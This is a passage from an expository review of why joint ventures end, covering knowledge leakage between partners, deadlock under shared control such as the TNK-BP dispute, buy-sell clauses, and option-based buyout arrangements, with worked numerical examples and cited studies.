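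In principle, the carmaker could pay the battery maker to teach it. If the carmaker could earn $9 million a year on its own afterward, it would make $84 million over the ten years, compared with $50 million if the battery maker withholds its knowledge. The battery maker would lose only $6 million by teaching. A payment of $20 million at the start would therefore leave both better off, even though the venture would end after two years. But the contract would be hard to write, because a court can check whether the battery maker handed over a blueprint but can't easily check whether its engineers explained everything they knew.

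Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2020), in *Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios*, model the problem in much this way. Firms choose whether to share knowledge, then bargain over the results knowing that either can walk away. Neither can promise in a contract to share or to stay, but a firm can reassure its partner in other ways, such as by limiting its own ability to learn. In the example, a carmaker that could earn $7 million alone does better if it restricts what its staff can learn, so that it could earn only $5 million alone. The battery maker then teaches, and the carmaker ends up with $6.5 million a year instead of $5 million.

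Arora and colleagues think this may help explain why Intel, Toyota and Cisco appear to have built internal barriers that limit what they learn from partners. A firm can also reassure its partner by teaching it more, because a partner with something to fall back on has less to fear from sharing. That would explain why Toyota was willing to teach its manufacturing methods to General Motors, a competitor. They add that although many firms enter alliances to learn, only a few seem to enter them intending to race.

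### Defenses against appropriation

Managers do worry about appropriation, in which a partner takes knowledge or other value beyond what the firms agreed. Arora and colleagues describe an alliance between Nypro, which made molded plastics, and Vistakon, a division of Johnson & Johnson, to develop molds for disposable contact lenses. The work required a lot of joint problem-solving, but Nypro's senior managers opposed integrating the two engineering teams more closely. Much of Nypro's technology was protected by secrecy rather than patents. Vistakon's engineers might learn the secrets and take jobs with Nypro's competitors, or Vistakon might use them to develop a different way of making lenses. The managers also feared that Vistakon would learn enough about Nypro's process to push down Nypro's prices in later supply contracts, which would have hurt Nypro even if Vistakon stayed in the alliance.

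Shared equity is one defense. Kogut compares each firm's investment to a hostage, and the partners also have to disclose more to each other, which makes cheating easier to notice. The protection is limited when the partners compete directly. If two carmakers sell similar cars to the same buyers, either may gain more by using a stolen idea in its own cars than it loses on its shares in the venture.

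Firms in that position can choose to do less together. In *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances*, Oxley and Sampson (2004) examined 208 research and development alliances that began in 1996, each involving at least one publicly traded maker of electronics or telecommunications equipment. In 63% of them, the partners shared only research and development, and in the rest they also shared manufacturing, marketing or both. Partners in the same industry or from the same country were more likely to limit the alliance to research and development, and competitors were especially reluctant to add joint marketing.

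Oxley and Sampson interpret this as a defense against leakage. Research partners can often divide up the work and control which documents they exchange, but firms that run a factory together can hardly avoid seeing how each other operates. This seems plausible, although a shared home country is a rough measure of competition in an industry where American and Japanese firms competed for the same customers. Some alliances were probably narrow for another reason. The overlap between partners' technologies strongly predicted whether they manufactured together, and firms with little overlap may not have understood each other's work well enough to do so.

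Equity and scope also affect each other. Oxley and Sampson found that partners were more likely to set up a joint venture when they planned to do more together, and that choosing a joint venture encouraged them to go beyond research. Firms can be more open with their partners when they feel protected by the joint venture.

Narrowing an alliance can delay a product, because engineers, factory managers and salespeople usually get it to market faster when they work together. By Khanna and colleagues' reasoning, a narrower alliance also leaves more of each firm's business outside, where the firm can use what it learns for its own benefit. Each firm therefore has more reason to take its partner's knowledge, even though less of it is available.

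The partners can also keep their technologies separate. Each develops its own part of the product and they combine them at the end, so each learns how the other's part connects but not how to make it. This works best when the product divides neatly, as a car and its battery pack may. It is harder to do with a battery cell, because its chemistry is hard to separate from the process that makes it.

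These defenses often fail, at least in research ventures between potential rivals. *The Structure and Performance of U.S. Research Joint Ventures* (Adams and Link, 2017) covers 142 ventures that began between 1991 and 2001 and included 397 partner firms. The government's Advanced Technology Program paid half the cost and required the firms to answer surveys. Losses of intellectual property were common and led to fewer patents than expected. To avoid splitting the revenue, the firms turned their joint research into products separately, if at all. On average, revenue from new products fell well short of the projects' costs.

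Adams and Link infer that the ventures failed because too many of the partners were potential competitors. They expect suppliers and customers to do better, since both gain when the final product sells. The low returns may partly reflect the program's purpose, which was to fund research that firms wouldn't have paid for themselves. Adams and Link also found that the prospect of later losing intellectual property reduced earlier invention, which supports the idea that partners hold back when they expect to lose knowledge. The results are weaker evidence that learning leads partners to separate, because research ventures are usually temporary from the start.

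### How much knowledge passes between partners

Mowery and colleagues used patents to measure how much partners learn. A patent cites the earlier patents it builds on, so a firm that absorbs its partner's technology should cite the partner's patents more. They compared citations before and after 792 alliances formed in 1985 and 1986, each with at least one American firm, and did the same for 858 random pairs of firms not allied with each other.

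On average, the allied firms didn't become more similar than the random pairs did, but their citations changed more, in both directions. In 191 of the alliances, the partners cited each other more, which suggests that knowledge had passed between them. In many others, they cited each other less. Mowery and colleagues think each of those firms was specializing in its own technology and relying on its partner for the rest. If so, the partners were becoming more dependent on each other, not less as they would in a learning race.

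Where knowledge did pass between partners, more passed in joint ventures than in contractual alliances, and less passed between firms in the same line of business. Mowery and colleagues found no sign that Japanese firms absorbed more than others, although popular commentary at the time held that Japanese companies were siphoning off their American partners' technology, and Hamel and others had suggested that Japanese firms tried harder to learn. Patents are an imperfect test of this, because much of what a firm could learn on a factory floor is never patented.

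In *The Dynamics of Technology Transfer*, Choi, Cui and colleagues (2025) studied 176 Chinese manufacturers that formed their first joint venture with a foreign multinational. The multinationals came from the United States and many other countries. The researchers matched each manufacturer with up to four firms that never formed such a venture but were in the same industry and had a similar size, export record and stock of patents. They then compared the two groups from five years before the venture began to seven years after.

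Four years after the ventures began, the Chinese partners' sales had risen by 27% relative to the matched firms, and their exports had improved. Their patents had also moved closer to the fields in which the foreign partner held patents. Choi and colleagues measured this shift against the foreign partner's patents in the year the venture began, so it can't come from the foreign partner moving toward the Chinese one.

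The patent result is better evidence of learning than the sales result, because a joint venture may raise a partner's sales by bringing in money, customers or prestige without teaching it anything. But firms already planning to enter a new technology may have looked for foreign partners who knew it, and matching on size and past patents can't rule that out. Still, Choi and colleagues found that Chinese firms with no link to these multinationals also began to cite their patents more, so the knowledge seems to have spread beyond the partners.

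Choi and colleagues also compared industries between 1999 and 2012. For each additional percentage point of foreign investment in an industry, a typical Chinese firm's sales growth over the period was about 0.09 percentage points higher and an American firm's was about 0.11 points lower. Their measure of foreign investment included businesses that foreign firms owned outright, so these figures don't isolate the effect of joint ventures.

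### From leakage to endings

Some of this was a bargain rather than appropriation, even if the foreign firms resented the terms. China often required them to transfer technology in exchange for access to its market. It banned explicit requirements after joining the World Trade Organization in 2001, but American officials argued that the pressure continued.

In Choi and colleagues' model, a partner can lose knowledge and still have good reason to stay in a venture. Leading American firms anticipate the leakage, recover part of its value when they negotiate with the Chinese partner, and still profit. Smaller American firms and workers bear most of the losses. In the model, a ban on American joint ventures in China from 1999 onward would have reduced the leading firms' profits by 22% but raised American welfare by 1.2%.

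Choi and colleagues didn't test whether the ventures with more leakage ended sooner. To do that, researchers would have to measure what each partner learned while the venture was still running, then compare the hazard rates of ventures with more and less learning. They couldn't simply infer learning from how a venture ended. Dussauge, Garrette and Mitchell's *Learning from competing partners*, for instance, uses the outcomes of alliances as indicators of learning, which assumes part of the connection. Researchers would also have to account for legal limits on ownership. China continued to limit foreign ownership in many high-tech industries after 2001, so some foreign firms that had learned all they needed couldn't buy out their partners.

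One of Choi and colleagues' findings comes closer to the learning view. American firms were more likely to form joint ventures in China where the technological gap between the two countries was larger, and in the model the ventures narrow that gap. As the gap narrows, new ventures should become less attractive, though firms may keep the ones they already have.

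## The view that shared control leads to deadlock

Partners can also fall out while each still needs the other. Most joint venture agreements give each partner a veto over certain decisions. A guide for managers from the Government of Canada (1990) lists common examples of these decisions, including large investments, sales of assets and the hiring or dismissal of key employees. A veto lets a partner block a decision but not impose one. Deadlock occurs when partners with vetoes cannot agree on a necessary decision.

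Suppose the battery plant has earned $100 million. The carmaker wants to spend the money on retooling, while the battery maker wants a dividend to repay a loan. Each blocks the other's proposal, so the money sits in the bank, which neither wanted. If the plant also needs a new chief executive, each can reject the other's candidates.

Hart and Moore assumed that joint owners always reach an efficient agreement in the end. The deadlock view needs a reason why they sometimes don't.

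### The cost of waiting

One reason for deadlock is that each partner hopes the other will give in first. Suppose each month of delay costs the carmaker $1 million and the battery maker, which has an impatient lender, $5 million. If both firms knew these figures from the start, the battery maker would probably concede at once. But both wait, because the carmaker can't see how impatient the lender is and the battery maker has every reason to pretend that it could wait for years.

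Sometimes one partner loses almost nothing from delay. For *International Joint Ventures in Developing Countries*, Miller, Glen and colleagues (1997) surveyed about 75 ventures between local and foreign companies. One made car parts in Turkey under the foreign partner's brand and could export only through that partner. When the parts became good and cheap enough to sell in Europe, the foreign partner had little interest in selling them because its own main factories were there. It could leave the arrangement unchanged, while the venture went without the exports.

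Investment disputes are awkward for a partner with little money. Miller and colleagues found that rapid expansion could require more capital than the local partner had. According to the Canadian guide, an agreement may require a partner that misses a payment to give up part of its stake or sell its shares at a bargain price. The poorer partner must then choose between approving the expansion at the risk of losing its shares and vetoing it, which stops the venture from growing.

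In *Strategy briefing*, Colley (2015) describes a case from his career as a manager. His company put its insulation business into an equally owned venture with a conglomerate about ten times its size, which supplied the investment and licensed its technology. The market then shrank. The conglomerate built up its own links with distributors and the venture hired its own sales force, so Colley's company no longer had much to contribute. Nobody else would buy its half because the venture depended on the conglomerate's technology. Colley thinks his company would have earned much more by selling the whole business at the start.

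### TNK-BP, 2008 to 2013

Deadlock can also occur in a very profitable business. BP, a British oil company, and AAR, a consortium of billionaires with Russian oil interests, set up TNK-BP in 2003 and each owned half of it. Stanford GSB's *TNK-BP (A)* reports BP's figure of more than $20 billion in dividends over the first five years.

BP and AAR wanted different things from TNK-BP. Its chief executive, Robert Dudley, whom BP had chosen, pushed for costly long-term investment. AAR's owners, who had made their fortunes quickly, grew frustrated with him, according to *TNK-BP saga raises questions about BP's handling of political risk*. They also wanted TNK-BP to be free to expand outside Russia, even where it would compete with BP. In 2008 AAR accused Dudley of running the company for BP's benefit and tried to remove him and four directors BP had nominated.

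That July, BP refused to approve $1.8 billion in dividends, citing the credit markets and the uncertainty around the company. A source inside BP gave another motive in The Moscow Times' *BP Blocks TNK-BP $1.8Bln Dividend*, saying that BP wanted to hurt the other shareholders because "They're there for the cash". BP was also delaying its own half of the money, so the tactic made sense only if AAR minded the delay more. AAR said publicly that it did not object to waiting. Stanford GSB's *TNK-BP (B)* recounts that Dudley left Russia later that month after losing his work visa, and that the settlement the partners announced in September included his resignation.

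AAR took over day-to-day control, and the partners got along for nearly two years. Then, in January 2011, BP agreed to swap shares with the state oil company Rosneft and explore the Arctic with it. AAR argued that BP had promised to offer such projects to TNK-BP first, and a London court froze the deal. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that AAR's board also met to discuss halting TNK-BP's dividends. BP had used the same tactic three years earlier. The Rosneft deal later collapsed.

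TNK-BP had independent directors whose votes could in principle settle a dispute between BP and AAR. Two of them, former German chancellor Gerhard Schröder and former Rio Tinto chairman James Leng, resigned in December 2011. Interfax's *TNK-BP ends year without the Arctic, a CEO and 2 directors* (2011) attributes the resignations to their reluctance to bear the burden of decisions during the dispute. In 2012 the company canceled a board meeting and postponed a dividend because the board lacked a quorum while the company looked for a replacement director, according to The Independent's *Fresh BP crisis as Russian joint venture breaks down*. Mikhail Fridman, who led AAR and had become TNK-BP's chief executive, resigned that May. A source close to AAR told The Moscow Times (2012), "The status quo cannot continue." In March 2013 Rosneft bought both partners' halves of the company.

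So the deadlock ended with a single owner, which was neither of the partners. It is also unclear how much of this outcome the deadlock caused. Interfax reported that managers kept raising production in 2011 despite the quarrel, so the deadlock mostly affected the board. Some observers in 2008 thought the Russian government was trying to regain control of the oil industry, and the eventual buyer was a state company. The expiry of a clause giving each partner the right of first refusal if the other sold may also have contributed to the first dispute. It expired at the end of 2007, a few months before the conflict broke out, and each side then suspected the other of secretly negotiating with a state company.

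### How goodwill wears away

Partners can also lose trust over much smaller matters. The Canadian guide found that prices for supplies were among the most common sources of friction. If the battery maker sells chemicals to the plant, it earns money as a supplier as well as an owner. The carmaker may suspect that the plant is paying too much, and there may be no market price to compare with what the plant pays.

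Ariño and de la Torre (1998), in *Learning from Failure*, followed a joint venture that failed and concluded that the partners' dealings affect the quality of their relationship, which in turn affects what happens next. A carmaker that trusts its partner, a battery maker, may let an odd invoice pass. After several disputes it may demand an audit, and the battery maker may take offense and block something the carmaker wants. No single disagreement in such a sequence needs to be serious enough to end the venture.

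### One parent in charge

The management scholar Peter Killing thought the best way to avoid such trouble was usually to let one parent run the venture. He studied 37 joint ventures, mostly between North American and Western European companies, and published his results in 1982. Miller and colleagues report that participants rated 36% of the ventures as poor performers. Killing attributed many of the difficulties to having two parents involved in management. A dominant parent can make decisions without waiting for the other to agree, even if it holds a minority of the shares. In one venture he studied, a parent with 24% of the shares was the only manager.

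The Canadian guide adopts much of this reasoning but also recommends splitting control by task. It describes a venture in which an Asian carmaker controlled purchasing and manufacturing while its North American partner controlled marketing and sales. Each could act alone in its own area, so fewer decisions could end in deadlock. The arrangement works less well for a decision that affects both areas, such as a redesign that raises costs but attracts more buyers.

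Evidence about ownership seems to contradict this view. Between 1981 and 1988, 58% of equally owned joint ventures in Canada survived, compared with 48% of those with a majority owner, according to the guide. Assuming a constant rate over seven years, those figures correspond to hazard rates of about 7.5% and 10% a year. *Research notes and communications factors in the instability of international joint ventures* (Blodgett, 1992) found that ventures between American multinationals and foreign companies were less stable when they started with uneven shares.

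According to the guide, a majority owner can outvote its partner once or twice, but a partner that keeps losing important votes stops trusting the majority owner and eventually wants to leave. Equal partners know they have to persuade each other.

Killing was writing about who manages a venture, while the Canadian figures and Blodgett's concern who owns it, so these results don't refute him. Blodgett also measured instability by whether partners renegotiated their contract, which can repair a venture, rather than by whether the venture ended. Survival is an ambiguous sign too, since two equal partners may stay together because they work well together or because neither can force an ending. Later research on control and performance is divided, with some studies favoring dominant control, others favoring shared control, and several finding no consistent relationship.

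### Naming a price

If deadlock can keep unhappy partners together, something else has to end the partnership. Often this is an exit clause in the contract, which gives partners certain rights when deadlock occurs. Pyle lists the main ones: a partner may force the other to buy its shares, force the other to sell, use a buy-sell clause, close the venture or look for an outside buyer. The first three lead to integration because they leave one partner in charge.

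Under a buy-sell clause, one partner names a price and the other must either buy or sell at that price. The partner naming the price doesn't know whether it will end up buying or selling, so it has a reason to name a fair one. How fair the price is depends on what each partner knows and how much cash each has.

Suppose A and B each own half of a venture that both know is worth $100 million to A and $80 million to B. A half is therefore worth $50 million to A and $40 million to B. B will sell its half at any price above $40 million and buy A's half at any price below that. A's threshold is $50 million.

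| Who names the price | Price of a half | What happens | A's gain or loss | B's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Just over $40 million | B sells | Gains almost $10 million | Gains almost nothing |
| B | Just under $50 million | A buys | Gains almost nothing | Gains almost $10 million |
| B, when A has no cash | $30 million | A has to sell | Loses $20 million | Gains $10 million |

When both partners have cash, A ends up with the venture no matter which partner names the price. This is efficient because A can do more with the venture. Who names the price determines only which partner gets the $10 million gain.

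When A has no cash, the clause gives the venture to the wrong owner. A would want to buy B's half for $30 million, but it can't pay, so it must sell its own. The Canadian guide warns of this and suggests having an independent party value the business. B's ability to name a low price is somewhat limited, because a lower price makes it easier for A to find a lender.

The partner that values the venture less can also do badly if it doesn't know what the other would pay. If B knows only its own valuation, it may name a price near $40 million and give A most of the gain.

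### Why partners hold their fire

Partners seldom use buy-sell clauses, even though the clauses look like a neat solution to deadlock. *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2009) cites a survey of 33 real-estate firms. All of them had such clauses in their agreements, but 82% said they rarely or never used them. The partners may not have reached the situations that trigger a clause, but Brooks and colleagues argue that partners also have a strategic reason for not using one.

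In one example, a business is worth nothing while two partners share it but $2 to a single owner. A partner who triggers the buy-sell clause can do no better than name $1 for a half, which leaves each with $1. If that partner instead makes a final offer of one cent for the other's half, the other does slightly better by accepting than by keeping half of nothing, and the first partner keeps almost the whole $2. The threat of continued deadlock therefore benefits whoever makes the offer, and the buy-sell clause removes that threat.

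Partners are even more reluctant when they don't know what the business is worth. Brooks and colleagues tested this with 116 students, who played partners each owning half of a business. Under shared ownership, the business had a three-in-four chance of being worth 150 tokens and a one-in-four chance of being worth 400. Sole ownership added 100 tokens. In one version, only one partner knew the true value and the other had to make the offer.

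Suppose the uninformed partner uses the clause and names a price of 125 for a half share. If the business is worth 250 to a single owner, that price is fair. If it is worth 500, the informed partner buys a half share worth 250 for 125. The uninformed partner gets 125 either way.

The uninformed partner could instead make a plain offer to buy the other half for 105. If the business is the less valuable kind, the other partner accepts, and the buyer nets 145 (250 minus 105). If it is the more valuable kind, the other partner refuses, and the uninformed partner keeps a half worth 200. The uninformed partner averages 158.75, more than the 125 from the clause. But a quarter of the time the two remain partners and lose the 100 that sole ownership would have added.

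The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Uninformed partners avoided the clause in 84% of their offers. When the business was valuable, 51% of the pairs in that version failed to reach a deal. Even when both partners knew the value, 15% of deals failed, although in theory none should have. Some students apparently turned down offers they considered unfair, and real owners who have quarreled for years might do so more often.

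A clause can matter even if nobody uses it. In the example of A and B, if B has the right to name a price and can get almost $50 million that way, it has no reason to accept $42 million in private talks. Brooks and colleagues similarly argue in a footnote that if partners expect to use the clause later, an offer made now has to come close to what the clause would bring them. Low use is therefore weak evidence that these clauses have little effect.

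Carlsberg's takeover of Scottish & Newcastle shows how a partner can be tempted to bypass a buy-sell clause. The two brewers shared Baltic Beverages Holding, a large Russian beer business, under an agreement that included such a clause. Carlsberg joined with Heineken to bid for the whole of Scottish & Newcastle instead of using the clause to name a price for its partner's half of the venture. The venture's chairman, John Nicolson, who also worked for Scottish & Newcastle, said Carlsberg thought it could get the business "on the cheap". Scottish & Newcastle went to arbitration, but after months of costly negotiation it accepted the takeover in 2008, which gave Carlsberg full control of the Russian business.

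A partner can also try to ignore a buy-sell clause. Michael Crain and William Northern each owned 50% of a Texas company, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Business Court Grants Summary Judgment and Enforces “Texas Shootout” Buy-Sell Clause* (2026). One gave notice under a mandatory buy-sell clause. The other didn't respond and argued that the first had violated the company agreement. In the Texas Judicial Branch's *Crain v. Northern* (2026), the court ruled that the owner who gave notice could enforce the deal and recover attorneys' fees. Such a ruling makes ignoring a notice a poor way to prolong a deadlock, at least where the contract is clear.

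Contracts often don't specify which partner should name the price. Landeo and Spier (2013) found in *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships* that this leads to unequal and inefficient outcomes when one partner knows more than the other. In the model by Brooks and colleagues, the clause can produce a fair price if the contract requires the better-informed partner to name it. That partner could be hard to identify in advance, particularly in a venture where one side knows the technology and the other knows the customers.

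### What the contracts contain

Buy-sell clauses are much less common in corporate joint ventures than in real estate. Ankura's *Dealmaker Briefing* (2022) examined the exit terms of 81 agreements from around the world and found such clauses in only 15%. The clauses almost always applied only after a negative event, such as deadlock or a breach of contract.

Other ways to leave were more common. The median agreement listed seven events that gave at least one partner the right to leave, and deadlock was among the most frequent. The agreement for BMW's Chinese venture with Brilliance listed 22. About 60% of the agreements let at least one partner leave without any such event, but 98% of those set conditions, such as giving the other partner the first chance to buy the departing partner's stake. An outsider has less reason to prepare a bid if the remaining partner can match it, so this condition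 also favors integration.

Ankura advises companies on joint ventures and their exits, and it benefits if clients think these terms need expert attention. It also doesn't explain how it chose the 81 agreements, so the percentages may not hold for smaller or less carefully drafted ventures. Contract terms are fairly easy to count, though, and some results went against Ankura's expectations. For example, it expected more agreements to fix a formula for the exit price, but fewer than 5% did.

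Many weaker partners end up bargaining over the buyout price after relations have broken down. Ankura recommends that the partner more likely to sell insist on a formula or an independent appraisal instead of a buy-sell clause. Some partners agree when they form the venture that one of them will have an option to buy the other's shares later.

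## The view that many endings are planned or useful

A firm sometimes shares a business because it may later want to own all of it. In a new market, it can't tell at the start how much the business will be worth, and sharing ownership reduces its loss if the business fails. Kogut argued in Chief Executive that joint ventures are often "options to divest or to expand". An option is a right, but not an obligation, to buy or sell something on agreed terms. One partner takes a stake and waits for the market to become clearer. If the venture does well, that partner buys out the other, which makes a profit on the sale.

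### What the right to buy is worth

Suppose the carmaker pays $60 million for half of the battery plant and the right to buy the other half for another $60 million in two years. The second half will be worth $100 million to the carmaker if electric cars sell well and $30 million if they sell badly, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If they sell well, the carmaker will buy the second half and gain $40 million; otherwise it will let the right lapse. The right is therefore worth $20 million on average, before discounting for the two-year wait.

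If the carmaker had bought both halves at the start, it would have paid $60 million for a second half worth $65 million on average, a gain of only $5 million. Waiting is better because the carmaker avoids owning the second half in a bad market.

In this example, the successful venture ends in a buyout while the disappointing one continues under two owners, so a researcher who treated survival as success would misclassify both.

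Uncertainty makes the right more valuable. If the second half might be worth $120 million or $10 million, its average value is still $65 million, but the right is now worth $30 million. Williamson thought surprises made shared control expensive, because the partners have to renegotiate after each one. Both effects can occur in the same venture. The carmaker may put up with two years of difficult meetings because it doesn't yet want to own the whole plant.

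If the battery maker would also value its half at $100 million or $30 million, selling it for $60 million in a good market would cost the battery maker exactly what the carmaker gains. It would want $20 million in advance for granting the right, and the two firms together would be no better off. Chi and McGuire (1996), in *Collaborative Ventures and Value of Learning*, showed that the chance of a buyout creates value for the partners only if they may come to value the venture differently.

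In their model, neither partner knows at the start which of them will have more use for the venture. Suppose the whole plant will turn out to be worth either $200 million or $60 million to each firm, with equal and independent chances. Half the time, the two valuations will differ. If the firms then go on sharing, one has a half worth $100 million and the other a half worth $30 million, or $130 million in total. If the firm with the higher valuation buys the other's half, the plant is worth $200 million. At a price of $65 million, each firm gains $35 million compared with sharing.

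Half of these ventures would end in integration even if the partners never quarreled and their joint committees cost nothing. Frequent buyouts alone therefore do not show that shared control works badly.

Researchers disagree somewhat about which kinds of uncertainty options theory covers. Chi and McGuire include doubts about the partner, since a foreign firm can start small, see how its local partner behaves and then decide how much technology to share. *What makes and what does not make a real option?* (2009) argues that options theory correctly predicts the size of a foreign investor's share only when the uncertainty resolves independently of the partners. Demand for electric cars would qualify, but whether the two firms can work together probably would not.

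### Growth and buyouts

Kogut tested his argument in *Joint Ventures and the Option to Expand and Acquire* (1991), using the 92 American manufacturing ventures whose hazard rates he had calculated. He reasoned that a partner should buy the venture when news from the product market raises its value. Unexpected growth in the market did make an acquisition more likely, but unexpected shortfalls in shipments had no effect on the likelihood of dissolution.

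Kogut took this asymmetry as strong support for the options view. A partner that wants to expand in a boom has a reason to act quickly, but in a slump it can wait, since the market may recover and an existing stake may cost little to keep. If large surprises of any kind tended to break up ventures, the shortfalls should have ended some of them too. *Explaining alternative termination modes of international joint ventures* found a similar asymmetry between acquisitions and divestments among Chinese ventures.

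But the link between growth and buyouts could have other explanations. A fast-growing venture needs money, and Miller and colleagues found that local partners sometimes couldn't supply it. Such a partner might sell in a boom even if nobody had planned a sale. The result for shortfalls is also limited evidence, because only some of the 92 ventures dissolved, and a small sample can easily miss a moderate effect.

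### A sale spread over several years

Some contracts make the likely ending fairly obvious. Kogut's example is a power-generation venture between ABB, a Swiss-Swedish engineering group, and its American competitor Westinghouse. ABB had the right to buy (a call option), and Westinghouse had the right to sell (a put option).

Suppose both options had a price of $60 million for Westinghouse's share. ABB would want to buy the share if it turned out to be worth more, and Westinghouse would want to sell if it turned out to be worth less. ABB would become the sole owner either way, unless the share was worth exactly $60 million or the two firms valued it differently. The outcome is much less certain with only a call option.

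Kogut described the venture between Westinghouse and ABB as a likely divestiture by Westinghouse. He suggested that Westinghouse either couldn't commit to leaving the business or was staying to help until ABB could run the American operations alone. He also thought the arrangement suited the industry, which was mature and had few competitors. If one partner bought the venture, the two would not each build new plants and drive prices down.

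This gives a different picture of some of the alliances that worried Hamel. In response to complaints about Japanese partners taking American technology, Kogut listed recent agreements by Honeywell in computers, Firestone in tires and Dresser in trucks, and asked whether these firms were just no longer willing to stay in those businesses alone. If so, they should compare what they earned from the venture with the price they would have received in an outright sale. A firm that has already decided to leave a business loses less when its partner learns how to run it.

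### Ownership that follows the investment

Partners may also plan a change of owner because they need to invest at different times. In Hart and Moore's model, sole ownership encourages the owner to invest but can discourage the other firm from investing. Nöldeke and Schmidt (1998), in *Sequential Investments and Options to Own*, found a solution for cases where one firm invests before the other. The first investor owns the asset at the start, and the second has an option to buy it later at a set price.

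Suppose the battery maker builds the plant, and the carmaker can then spend $50 million redesigning its cars around the new cells. The battery maker can install a good production line for $100 million or a poor one for $40 million. With the redesign, the plant is worth $250 million if the line is good and $160 million if it is poor. Without the redesign, those values fall to $60 million and $40 million. The carmaker won't pay for the redesign unless it will own the plant.

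After all costs, the good line yields $100 million for the two firms together and the poor one $70 million. But suppose the firms negotiate the sale only after the line is built, and split the gain from the sale equally. The battery maker then pays the whole extra cost of the good line and gets only part of the benefit, so it makes more money by installing the poor one. An option to buy the plant for $190 million can remove that incentive.

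| Terms of the sale | Battery maker's profit with the good line | Battery maker's profit with the poor line |
|---|---|---|
| Firms negotiate a price after the line is built | $30 million | $35 million |
| Carmaker has an option at $190 million, open until after the redesign | $90 million | $35 million |
| Carmaker has the same option, but it expires before the redesign | $30 million | $35 million |

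If the line is good, the carmaker redesigns its cars, buys the plant for $190 million and makes $10 million. If the line is poor, the carmaker refuses to pay that much, and the battery maker has to accept a lower price. The battery maker therefore installs the good line.

The option works only if it stays open until after the redesign. If it expired earlier, the carmaker could let it lapse and negotiate a price of $130 million, which would raise its own profit from $10 million to $70 million. The battery maker would foresee this and install the poor line. While the option is open, the battery maker can refuse to negotiate, because it knows the carmaker will do best by redesigning the cars and then buying.

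Nöldeke and Schmidt's real-world example is Arcor, a telecommunications company that began in January 1997. Its owners were the German railway Deutsche Bahn and a consortium of Mannesmann, AT&T and Unisource. Deutsche Bahn was to build a cable network along its tracks for 4 to 5 billion marks, while the consortium supplied technology and marketing. Deutsche Bahn started with 50.2% of the shares, but the consortium had an option to raise its stake to 74.9% in 1999 at a price agreed in advance. If Deutsche Bahn built a bad network, the consortium could decline to buy the extra shares, leaving the railway with cables that were worth much less without the consortium's help.

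Under this option Deutsche Bahn would have kept a minority stake, so control would have changed hands but ownership would still have been shared. Nöldeke and Schmidt acknowledge that their model doesn't explain why an option would cover only part of the shares. They also prove their result only when uncertainty is small. If demand for electric cars might collapse, the carmaker could refuse to buy even a well-built plant, so the battery maker would have less reason to build one.

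*Optimal Allocation of Ownership Rights in Dynamic R&D Alliances* (Rosenkranz and Schmitz, 2001) applies similar reasoning to research, where firms decide both how much know-how to disclose and how hard to work. A firm can't take back know-how once it has disclosed it, so in some situations the best owner changes over time. For example, a firm might insist on owning part of a patent before it explains what it knows. Once it has explained everything, the partners no longer need to reward it for disclosure and may do better to give the patent to whichever firm has the most work left to do.

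An option to buy out a partner can also help pay that partner for teaching. Chi and McGuire describe a venture in which the firm with the technology starts with a large share and earns most of the profit. The other firm buys that share only after learning enough to want the whole business. The first firm then has a reason to teach well, and the second is less likely to overpay. But the second firm could learn everything and then leave or demand a lower price. Chi and McGuire therefore expect the arrangement to work better for physical assets than for know-how that the law protects poorly.

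### Telling a planned exit from any other

Almost any venture's history can be described in terms of options. A partner that buys has used its option to expand, one that sells has used its option to withdraw, and one that does neither is keeping both options open. *Explaining alternative termination modes of international joint ventures* describes the outcomes this way, but notes that a contract may or may not give anyone the right to buy or sell. Without such a right, a partner's "option" may be no more than the freedom to make an offer, which everyone has. If that freedom counts as an option, no ending could be evidence against the view.

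The claim that partners planned a particular exit is easier to test. An option in the original contract for a named partner to buy from a certain date, as in Arcor's case, is good evidence of a plan. A right that arises only after a deadlock or a breach is much weaker evidence, because partners may include it as protection without planning to end the venture. Gulati, Sytch and Mehrotra (2008) discuss exit planning partly as this kind of protection, since many alliances end when the business environment or a partner's strategy changes.

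Partners who expect a sale may agree on a price or a pricing formula at the start, though few of the agreements in Ankura's sample contained a formula. A missing formula doesn't rule out a plan, because the partners may have preferred to leave the price to an appraiser. If the price is fixed, the option holder's decision to buy should depend on the venture's value. A carmaker that could buy its partner's half for $60 million should do so when the half is worth $100 million and decline when it is worth $30 million. If holders often did the opposite, that would be strong evidence against the options view.

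A planned exit should also come at a sensible time, such as when the option period opens or when the first partner has finished its investment. The partner that expects to sell might spend the months before training the buyer's staff. If a buyout follows a boardroom fight and a year of argument over the price, it was probably unplanned, even if the contract allowed it.

The best evidence against the view that most endings are planned is *Intended and unintended termination of international joint ventures*, by Makino, Chan and colleagues (2007). They called an ending intended if the venture had achieved its original purpose, and unintended if unforeseen events had prevented it from continuing. About 90% of endings were unintended, although the proportion varied noticeably with the venture's purpose.

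These categories don't match the options view exactly. A firm that buys an option expects to learn something but doesn't know what, so a buyout after a surprise boom could be classified as unintended even if the contract had provided for it. But planned endings would be the majority only if at least 41 of every 90 endings classified as unintended were of this kind.

### Endings that come too late

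An unplanned ending can still be useful. In the example of the plant worth $200 million to one firm and $60 million to the other, a buyout added $70 million in value whether or not anyone had planned it. Gomes-Casseres asked in the title of a 1987 article whether joint venture instability was a problem. Other work, such as *The Trap of Continual Ownership Change in International Equity Joint Ventures*, takes a more negative view of instability.

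In *Your Alliances Are Too Stable*, Ernst and Bamford (2005) went further than Gomes-Casseres's question, arguing that companies routinely fail to fix alliances that perform badly, reduce the risks they run in them, or even expand the successful ones. They also reported that joint ventures lasted five to seven years on average. Many ventures could still have lasted too long, even though that average seems short. If half ended after two years and the rest after ten, for example, the average would be six years, and many in the second group might have done better to end sooner.

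Ernst and Bamford have both made careers of advising companies on joint ventures, including how to restructure them, so they benefit if executives find their argument convincing. Still, research on deadlock partly supports the argument. Partners can stay together even when both would gain from parting, as many of the students in Brooks and colleagues' experiment did.

Reuer's *Joint venture ownership changes and parent firm performance* examined several hundred ventures and distinguished nine kinds of instability. It relied on an event study, which uses changes in a company's share price to estimate how news affects its value. The end of a venture often reduced the parent firm's value but in certain circumstances increased it. Reuer concluded that keeping a venture going can also be costly if the parent has better uses for its resources.

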